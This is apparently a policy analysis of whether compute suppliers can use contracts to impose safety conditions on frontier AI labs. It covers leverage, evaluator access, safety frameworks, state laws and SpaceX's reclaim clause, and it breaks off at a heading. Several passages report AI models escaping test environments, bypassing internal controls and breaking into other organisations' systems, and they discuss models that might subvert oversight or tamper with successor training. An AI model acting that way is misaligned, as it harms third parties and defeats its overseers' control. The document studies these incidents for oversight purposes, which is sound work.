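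Totals may not show how much a lab depends on a supplier in the short run. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute and infrastructure bill. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX earned almost exactly that amount from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has reported to be Anthropic. If so, SpaceX has the most immediate leverage over Anthropic of any supplier, and either side can end their agreement at short notice from early 2027. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing is probably smaller than its share of the bill, since Anthropic says that short-term compute costs significantly more.

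### Once the contract is signed

AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable, including minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic can cancel part of another $218 billion. OpenAI had made no public filing of its own by mid-November, and its suppliers' documents and company announcements don't disclose the cancellation terms for $688 billion of its commitments. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Oracle, Microsoft or Amazon could stop supplying OpenAI immediately.

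A signed contract protects the lab as well as the supplier, even if the lab can't cancel at will. Anthropic can end its agreement with any of the three big cloud providers if that provider commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. If Google switched off Anthropic's machines over a safety condition that wasn't in the contract, that would probably be such a breach. Anthropic could then end the agreement, and Google would lose whatever remained of the $121.3 billion.

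The time to ask for a safety condition is therefore when the lab wants something new, which happens often. Anthropic signed its current Google agreement in March 2026, and the two companies amended it through October. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of commitments that Anthropic signed or amended after June. Anthropic also plans to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, partly to Google, for capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

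A supplier in such a negotiation can withhold only the new capacity, which is a smaller share of the lab's compute than everything the supplier provides. If the supplier in the example could hold back 10% of the lab's compute instead of 30%, the lab's loss would fall from $6 billion to $2 billion, and the lab would comply only if it thought the supplier was more than 50% likely to refuse the sale. But a lab that has planned its next model around a particular data centre may find it very hard to do without that 10%.

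### Signs that supply is loosening

For most of 2026, a lab that lost a supplier would have had trouble finding another. Large labs and cloud companies had contracts of up to five years for nearly all new chips, and rentals of less than three years had almost stopped, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. In November, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10%, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types. By then, buyers could reserve 20,000 GB300 chips for use from February 2027.

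Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX began offering them to others at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. More supply is coming because new American export rules have stopped some customers abroad from renting advanced chips, which leaves about 300 megawatts of capacity without tenants. In June, JPMorgan also expected shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

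This weakens a supplier's leverage, but less than the falling prices suggest. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that rents are falling mainly for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer, while tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports the same split). Musk rents out large clusters, so he benefits if people believe this. But one would expect it anyway, since a lab can answer users' questions on many small clusters but needs thousands of fast-linked chips to train a frontier model. The largest labs also need far more than 20,000 chips. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic covered about 325,000 when SpaceX described it in June.

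AI labs can sign compute contracts faster than suppliers can build the capacity. Anthropic arranged $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, but much of that capacity still has to be built. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's wider commitments depend on conditions such as financing and permits or can be terminated, and nearly all of that $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027. A lab that lost a major supplier today could probably sign with a new one within weeks and move its everyday services within a few months, but it would probably wait considerably longer for the capacity to train its next model.

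### What a cut-off costs the supplier

The lab's decision depends on how likely it thinks the supplier is to cut it off, which depends on how much money the supplier would lose by doing so. Suppose the lab in the example spends half its revenue on compute and pays every supplier the same price. The supplier with a 30% share then earns $6 billion a year from the lab, or $500 million a month. If the machines stand idle for two months before someone else rents them, the supplier loses $1 billion, minus what it saves on electricity. It will carry out its threat only if making the lab more careful, or showing the next lab that it keeps its word, is worth more to it than that loss.

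A shortage of compute strengthens the supplier's position, because the lab takes longer to replace its machines and the supplier finds new tenants sooner. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX telling the US securities regulator in June that if its Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". By late November SpaceX was advertising the returned H200s at a discount. Even at that price, 50,000 idle chips cost their owner about $180 million a month in lost rent. A glut would weaken a supplier's threat to cut off a lab and increase the supplier's losses if it did so.

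Some suppliers can afford to lose an AI lab's business far more easily than others. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each supplier's Anthropic contract with the supplier's own revenue. The contract is worth between 1.5% and 4.1% of revenue for Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but 63% for SpaceX and about 23 times revenue for the young cloud company Nscale, which could hardly threaten Anthropic. OpenAI matters much more to Microsoft than Anthropic does. It brought in $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, in the quarter to September (Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*), and accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue (Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). Oracle has the largest share of OpenAI's commitments, but it may be among the suppliers least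 able to use that share as leverage, because it has raised large sums to fulfil the contract.

#### Shareholdings and loans

A supplier that owns part of a lab may lose more from a fall in the value of its stake than from lost revenue if it cuts the lab off. Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. If a cut-off reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's minimum payments in an average year. Anthropic's managers can work this out too, and they would be right to doubt a threat from Amazon to cut off service.

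Suppliers that lend to a lab have a similar problem. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of rent. If Broadcom took its chips back, it would damage the business that has to repay those notes.

A supplier that owns shares in a lab has a reason to want it to be careful, since a catastrophe would also destroy the value of those shares. But cutting the lab off would certainly cost the supplier money right away, while the catastrophe may never happen. Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, but the two companies do have influence through the money they have yet to invest. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon up to $15 billion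 as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. These conditions reward growth, but a supplier negotiating its next investment could add a safety milestone, and delaying a payment is a much more believable threat than switching off a data centre.

#### Rival models

A supplier with its own frontier models may instead be tempted to cut a lab off too readily. It can use the freed machines for its own products, so it loses less from a cut-off and may even gain customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete. Musk has said he wants to use all the unrented capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre to train SpaceX's own models.

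A supplier that competes with the lab can therefore make a more credible threat than one that only rents it computing power, though its motives are more suspect. Google competes with Anthropic and also owns a large stake in it, and it isn't obvious which interest would prevail. The two interests don't cancel out, because Google might be too lenient about a danger that both companies share and too strict about a release that threatens its own sales.

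### Whether someone else will sell

A supplier willing to refuse a sale may still think refusal is pointless because the lab will buy elsewhere. Drug makers' attempts to stop American states from getting drugs for executions are an unusually good test of this objection, because the drug makers used contract terms much like those of an arms sale and the states had years to find substitutes.

In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it. States turned to pentobarbital for executions, a sedative that the Danish company Lundbeck sold in the United States as Nembutal. Lundbeck objected to this use but did not want to withdraw a drug that doctors used against severe epileptic seizures. In July 2011 it began to review every order and to refuse prisons in states that carried out lethal injections. Other buyers had to sign a form promising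 that the drug was for their own use, that they would not pass it on without Lundbeck's written permission, and that they would not make it available for capital punishment. The form was in effect an end-use undertaking with a re-transfer consent clause. When Lundbeck sold the product to another company, Akorn, later that year, it required Akorn to keep the restrictions.

Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, adopted similar terms in May 2016 for seven drugs. Its distributors had to promise not to resell the drugs to prisons for lethal injections, and government buyers had to certify that they would use them only for patient care and would not pass them on. More than twenty other manufacturers had already set restrictions, so Pfizer's decision removed the last unrestricted source of approved drugs for executions.

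Executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021. The drug makers did not cause all of the decline, since juries had been imposing fewer death sentences since the 1990s and the pandemic delayed executions in 2020 and 2021. Their effect is clearer in individual states. South Carolina, whose officials said they could not obtain the drugs, executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024. Ohio has not executed anyone since July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, said he feared that manufacturers would stop selling medicines to the state if it used their products to kill prisoners. This threat to Ohio's other purchases was effective, but using pressure outside the deal makes a supplier's power hard to defend.

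Other states found ways round the restrictions:

- Texas used up its old pentobarbital and in 2013 switched to batches made to order by a *compounding pharmacy*, which mixes drugs itself.
- Florida, Oklahoma and others used midazolam, a weaker sedative. An Oklahoma prisoner took 43 minutes to die in April 2014, and an Arizona prisoner nearly two hours that July.
- Many states made their suppliers' names secret. South Carolina resumed executions after passing such a law in 2023.
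- Alabama used nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina a firing squad in March 2025.

By 2025 the United States was back above 40 executions a year, so the restrictions on supplying drugs for executions delayed them, for a long time in some states, but didn't end them. States could also get around the restrictions. In 2017 Arkansas obtained a Pfizer drug through the distributor McKesson, which said the state had misled it about the purpose. McKesson asked for the drug back, but Arkansas refused and executed four men in eight days. A chip seller could also be misled and fail to get its product back, but a cloud provider could cut off the customer because it still controls the machines.

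A frontier lab would find it much harder than a prison to replace its supplier. A small pharmacy can secretly make the few grams of drug needed for an execution, but nobody can secretly assemble tens of thousands of linked chips, and few companies have them to rent. However, the drug makers gave up almost no revenue by refusing prisons, and they protected their reputation with doctors and investors, while a large compute supplier would give up billions. Its leverage is therefore probably limited more by its willingness to refuse a sale than by the number of other sellers.

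The midazolam executions also show that a substitute can be worse than the original. A lab that leaves a demanding cloud provider may end up with one that keeps poorer records or guards its machines less well. The supplier should weigh this risk before refusing to sell, particularly if its condition was about security.

A state that wanted to execute someone could meet the drug makers' condition only by giving up the execution, or at least the drug, so it had a strong reason to keep looking for another source. A lab could meet most safety conditions and still build and sell its models. In the example, switching suppliers costs the lab $6 billion and complying costs it $1 billion. Another supplier may well be willing to sell to the lab, but the lab has no financial reason to switch unless switching becomes cheaper than complying.

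## Choosing commitments that a supplier is competent to judge

A lab that would rather comply than switch suppliers will do roughly what its contract requires, so the supplier has to choose the right requirements. There is good reason to doubt that it can. Nvidia knows how to design chips and Oracle knows how to run data centres, but neither skill enables a company to judge whether a model is safe.

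### What a supplier could get wrong

The safety of a frontier model depends on what it can do, how it behaves outside tests, and how well the lab's safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them. Even specialists with full access disagree about this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A cloud provider's sales team will not settle a question on which METR and Anthropic differ after studying the same data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the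 capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

A supplier without the expertise to judge a commitment could forbid something useful. For example, if a cloud provider worried about cyberattacks and barred labs from training models to find weaknesses in software, the labs couldn't build tools that find and repair those weaknesses before criminals discover them.

A supplier could also approve a useless safeguard. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the top labs already have systems meant to stop their models from launching cyberattacks. But the OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. If a supplier had asked OpenAI beforehand whether it isolated its test models, OpenAI could honestly have answered yes. The supplier's approval might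 then have reassured customers and officials who would otherwise have looked harder, which is arguably worse than having no condition.

Some suppliers do know a lot about frontier models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a safety framework, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google DeepMind. But conflicts of interest can still make them unsuitable judges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that its evaluators have expertise in assessing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, so they fail the second requirement regardless of their expertise. Oracle would be a less suspect judge of OpenAI's models because it has no frontier lab of its own, but it would probably judge them much less well.

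The objection therefore holds if a supplier wants to decide for itself whether a model is safe, but it is much weaker if the supplier asks for commitments and can tell whether the lab has met them.

### Four kinds of commitment

Commitments differ in how much someone has to know to tell whether the lab has kept them.

| What the lab promises | Example | What someone has to judge | Who can judge it |
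|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The lab publishes a safety framework | Whether it is public and covers the agreed topics | The supplier |
| An event takes place | An outside audit every year, or an incident report within three days | Whether it happened, when, and who did it | The supplier |
| A practice is followed | The lab guards its model weights, or limits what its staff and agents may do with unreleased models | Whether daily conduct matches the promise | The supplier for some security measures, otherwise an independent evaluator |
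| An outcome holds | The model will not help anyone make a biological weapon | Whether the evidence supports the claim | An independent evaluator, and only as an opinion |

The promises that are easiest for a supplier to judge are also the easiest for a lab to keep without becoming safer. A lab can publish a safety framework and ignore it. An audit is better because an outsider has to examine something, although the lab may look for a lenient auditor. If a supplier requires incident reports, a lab that searches hard for incidents will have more to report than one that doesn't. A supplier that punished labs for reporting would soon get fewer reports, so it should treat a late or missing report, rather than the incident itself, as the breach.

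Security is the practice that a cloud provider is best placed to judge. A trained model is made up of numbers called *weights*, and anyone who copies them can run the model. When a lab stores its weights on a provider's machines, protecting those machines is already part of the provider's business. The provider can tell the lab to use stronger access controls without having to judge any question about biology. A chip seller is less able to judge a lab's security.

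Suppliers are poorly placed to check whether a lab keeps to limits on internal use. To find out whether its researchers let an unreleased model work unsupervised, someone has to read the lab's records and talk to its staff. Labs are unlikely to give that access to a supplier, particularly one with competing models, so an independent evaluator needs to do the checking.

Suppliers should not make service depend on an outcome such as "the model is safe". The lab can't truthfully guarantee it, and even the best evaluator can only say how well the evidence supports it. Suppose Anthropic's contract with Google had said that service would stop once a model crossed the early warning threshold. In the autumn, Google would have had to choose between Anthropic's view and METR's assessment of "plausible", with billions of dollars depending on the answer.

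The contract could instead require Anthropic to submit its assessment to an outside reviewer and to answer the reviewer's disagreements in writing within, say, 30 days. Google could tell whether Anthropic had done both without having a view on the threshold. This is weaker than a guarantee of safety, since a lab could answer badly and carry on, but a board, a journalist or a regulator could at least use a bad answer to a specific criticism.

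### How banks borrow expertise

Banks had a similar problem when they financed dams, mines and pipelines, because they couldn't judge, for example, whether a dam would ruin a fishery. In 2003, ten banks adopted the *Equator Principles*, which draw on the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that finances private companies. A bank that adopts the principles agrees to lend for large projects only if the borrower meets environmental and social standards.

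The bank first sorts the project into one of three categories by how much damage it could do. For the riskiest projects, the borrower must produce an environmental and social assessment, which a consultant independent of the borrower reviews for the lenders. The borrower's promises then go into the loan agreement, so breaking them can put the loan at risk, and outside experts monitor the project until the loan ends. The bankers have to know which projects are risky and whether the consultant is competent, but they don't need the consultant's expertise.

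A compute supplier could copy most of this. The lab would write the risk assessment, an independent evaluator would review it, and the supplier would act on the review. Like a lender, the supplier would concentrate on its riskiest customers, the few labs that train frontier models.

It is less clear whether the principles have prevented much damage. Scholtens and Dam (2007), in *Banking on the Equator*, found that banks that had signed had significantly stronger social and environmental policies than banks that hadn't, but this may only be because careful banks were keener to sign. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, are more hopeful, arguing that banks that adopted the principles partly for show came under pressure to live up to them. Wörsdörfer (2013), in *10 Years Equator Principles*, criticizes weak transparency, monitoring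 and enforcement. None of these studies measured the effects on rivers and villages near the projects. Outsiders would struggle to do so because banks mostly publish the number of projects they reviewed and seldom the reviews themselves.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows how a borrowed standard can fail. The version of the Equator Principles in force at the time let projects in rich countries rely largely on compliance with local law. Most of the pipeline's lenders had signed the principles, and they financed it over the objections of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which said that the pipeline threatened its water and that the authorities had not consulted it properly. After the protests, signatory banks pushed for a revision, and since 2020 they have had to consider whether local law fails to cover any of a project's specific risks. A compute supplier that asked only for compliance with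 the law would be open to the same criticism.

Banks could also leave the Equator Principles, as four of the largest American banks did in 2024, including Citigroup, one of the original ten members. Although the Principles are good evidence that a company can set conditions on matters it doesn't understand, they give compute suppliers rather weak evidence that such conditions work.

### Standards a contract could adopt

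A supplier can use existing safety standards instead of inventing its own. There are several, and most of the important labs have already signed up to them or must obey them.

The labs' safety frameworks are an obvious place to start. METR identified nine elements that recur in the twelve published frameworks. The last column of the table is an estimate of how far a supplier could judge each element without an evaluator.

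| Element | Policies that contain it | What a supplier could check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds, beyond which a model needs new safeguards | 9 of 12 | That the lab has set them |
| Security of model weights | 11 | A good deal, on its own machines |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | That the lab describes them |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | That they exist |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | That they exist |
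| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Very little |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Whether the lab reports results on schedule |
| Internal and external oversight | 12 | Whether the lab has appointed a reviewer |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | Whether the lab has published its changes |

Three of the four most common elements commit a lab to rather little. All twelve companies have some form of oversight and a way of changing their policy, but only seven commit to testing models in a way that avoids underestimating what they can do. A supplier that can't check the quality of a test has particular reason to want this commitment about testing.

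The list works well as a minimum standard: a supplier could require every frontier lab's framework to contain all nine elements, and a competent lawyer could confirm that it does. Some existing policies would have to change. In METR's comparison, neither xAI's policy nor Amazon's had conditions for halting development, so Amazon would have to amend its own policy before it could fairly ask Anthropic to include all nine elements. Nvidia's policy had neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment.

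Two frameworks can both be complete and still differ in strictness. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Meta based its thresholds on how far its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which on one reading excludes dangers that a competitor's model already poses. If a supplier holds each lab to its own framework, the lab with the stricter framework must meet a higher standard, even though the same rule applies to both.

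#### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 is more useful for a condition about events. Under it, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
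- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

A supplier can check without any technical knowledge whether a lab has appointed an external auditor and whether the auditor has reported to the board. But the accord is much too vague to use as it stands. It doesn't specify how often the auditor should report or how much access the auditor should get, and a lab could call almost any consultant independent. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually fill some of the gaps. At least one commercial standard for AI safety audits also exists, from the start-up AIUC. Deutscher reports that AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American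 firms gave input on it. Those executives buy AI products, so they may have cared more about reliability than about preventing catastrophes.

#### The three state laws

State laws are firmer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as quoted by METR. The words "comply with" matter most, because they make it illegal for a lab to ignore its own framework. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

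New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, making it the first state law to do so.

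The main reason for a contract to repeat what the law already demands is that it can carry a much larger penalty. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The lab in the earlier example takes in that much about every 13 minutes, while losing its supplier would cost it $6 billion. A contract can also take effect earlier than the law. A supplier negotiating now could ask for the Illinois audit in 2027, a year before the law requires it.

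A supplier could build a respectable condition from these texts without writing its own. It would require the California framework with all nine of METR's elements, incident reports by New York's deadline (with a copy to the supplier), the Illinois audit and the accord's board committee. Nearly all of these requirements concern documents and events, so the supplier would still depend on the auditor, and therefore on what the auditor gets to see, to learn whether the lab's practices are any good.

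### Evaluators inside the labs

Until this autumn, outside evaluators mostly saw what a lab chose to show them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's August report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a supplier relying on such a review would still not have known whether other reviews had been blocked.

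In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Six METR staff have since moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

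OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on announcements by the evaluators Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), and on the terms Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Known terms |
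|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
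| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Only some of this is the kind of audit a supplier would need. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He welcomes the programme overall but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

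The rules on publication are more encouraging. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A supplier could treat a long list of such refusals as a warning without understanding the science.

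#### What a supplier would learn

The best indication of what a supplier would get is probably METR's November study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the study, METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say this and to list what was missing.

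The chair of the House of Commons business committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic would not provide the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, said in a letter of 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

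If a parliamentary committee can't see the evidence, Google and Microsoft certainly won't, because they also develop AI and the evidence might speed up their work. A supplier should expect to receive the evaluator's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. That is tolerable if the condition depends only on the conclusions, as when a bank relies on its consultant, but it makes the choice of evaluator very important.

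Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is the wrong choice because it has too few staff, it is socially too close to the people it evaluates, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. It states on its website that it runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but that it accepts free use of the companies' models for its work.

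A compute contract could address the complaint about authority better than the labs' own promises do. If supply depends on the evaluator's access, a lab that dismisses the evaluator after an unwelcome report risks losing its compute. This would make evaluators more like the bank examiners Amodei likes to compare them to, since a bank can't dismiss its examiner. The contract could also require a cooling-off period between working for a lab and evaluating it. But it can't increase the number of evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if five suppliers each demanded a separate audit of each lab, the same few dozen people would probably have to do them all. Suppliers should therefore accept an audit the lab has already commissioned if its terms are good enough.

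"Admit an independent evaluator" is therefore too loose a condition. At a minimum, the supplier should ask that the evaluator can examine the lab's most capable internal models and speak to its staff, that the lab can't veto publication, and that the evaluator may state what the lab withheld. The supplier can check for all of these terms by reading the lab's agreement with the evaluator.

### Models that a lab keeps for itself

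Outside testing used to concentrate on the finished model, shortly before its public release. A safety condition that followed the same pattern, by barring release without an independent test, would not cover internal use. A lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model inside a company might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Mascellino reports four cases, before release or outside ordinary use, in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems. A break-in like this is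 just as harmful to those organisations if the model is not yet on sale.

Labs can also use internal models to develop the next ones faster. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed. A condition that applied only to releases would do nothing about this, and might make it slightly worse. If only released models were audited, labs would have one more reason to keep their strongest models in-house.

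Some frameworks only partly close this gap. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs security controls during development, but it doesn't need the full safeguards against severe harm until deployment. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the policy requires safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. California's law goes further and requires a framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use. A supplier that relies on a lab's framework should check that it covers those risks.

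Compute suppliers have less excuse than most for looking only at releases, because a cloud provider runs a model from the start of training, before the public sees it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests assessing companies periodically instead, whether or not they are launching a product. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed each company as a whole, in an exercise designed to be repeated.

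A safety condition could work the same way, with a quarterly review of the most capable model the lab is using, wherever it runs. If the review covered only models run on the supplier's own hardware, a lab with several suppliers could move its riskiest work to one with no such condition. Fixed dates would prevent the lab from delaying the review by delaying a launch.

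## Writing the undertaking, the resale clause and the penalty

A supplier that has settled on a requirement, such as a quarterly review, still has to write it into a contract and decide what happens if the lab fails to meet it. SpaceX is the only compute supplier publicly known to have claimed a right to cut off a lab over harmful AI, and its wording is a useful example of what to avoid.

### SpaceX's right to "reclaim the compute"

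On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX was also a competitor, since it had absorbed Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI. Three months earlier Musk had called Anthropic "evil" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes posts on X in which Musk explained why he had changed his mind. He wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, learning what they did to make Claude good for humanity, and was impressed. He said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps" toward the same goal, and that SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

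Musk had stated two conditions. The first, that a lab take the right steps, concerns how the lab works, and he had looked into that beforehand, if only by talking to people. The second, attached to the right to reclaim the compute, depends on an outcome.

Perhaps neither condition binds anyone. Euronews (2026) pointed out that the right to reclaim was missing from the press release and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. SpaceX has not published the contract. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreements, and SpaceX replied on 1 June that it did not have to, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

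The exit terms, at least, are public, though they kept changing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the first version, and about a week later The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported Musk's correction. Cape Fear Advisors compare the two companies' prospectuses.

| Source | Monthly rent | When either side can first give 90 days' notice |
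|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's filing, 20 May | $1.25 billion | No minimum period mentioned |
| Musk on X, late May | Not mentioned | After a 180-day lease |
| SpaceX's prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |

From early 2027, SpaceX can end its contract with Anthropic without showing that Claude has harmed anyone. It told the regulator that either party could end the contract "without adverse contractual consequences". A separate right to reclaim the machines for harm would only let SpaceX act faster, or act during the months when ordinary notice is impossible.

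But a right to leave for any reason is not a safety condition, because the lab cannot keep its machines by being careful. Musk said in May that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply got "super tight", although he promised a "reasonable off-ramp". Anthropic could therefore lose Colossus however careful it was, and SpaceX could also overlook unsafe practices because the rent is good.

The two companies did more business together over the following months. In July, when a user on X suggested that Musk could cripple Anthropic, he answered "That's not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. By October the planned rent had more than doubled. In November, after a report that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but that the opposite might well happen (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*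 (2026)). Anthropic also declined to renew its lease on the older H200 chips, so it seemed closer to leaving than SpaceX was to cutting it off.

If SpaceX did put Musk's sentence in the contract, Anthropic's lawyers would have trouble working out what it forbids. A Claude agent that breaks into a company's network harms that company, but calling that harm to humanity is a stretch. Anthropic had disclosed such break-ins by the end of September, and SpaceX was still amending its agreements with Anthropic in October, so SpaceX presumably didn't count them as harm to humanity. If a terrorist uses Claude to design a pathogen, it is debatable whether the AI has "engaged in actions" or only the terrorist has. Someone who thinks AI is putting people out of work could argue that the harm has already begun.

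Musk's sentence doesn't name a judge either. Willison presumes that Musk would decide, and calls the arrangement a new form of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision". The sentence also sets no standard of evidence, so SpaceX might act on a newspaper story or wait years for a court's findings. It could then switch the machines off the same afternoon or allow three months. A clause this loose lets a supplier decide whether humanity has been harmed according to whether it wants to keep the rent or hurt a competitor.

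### The contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus

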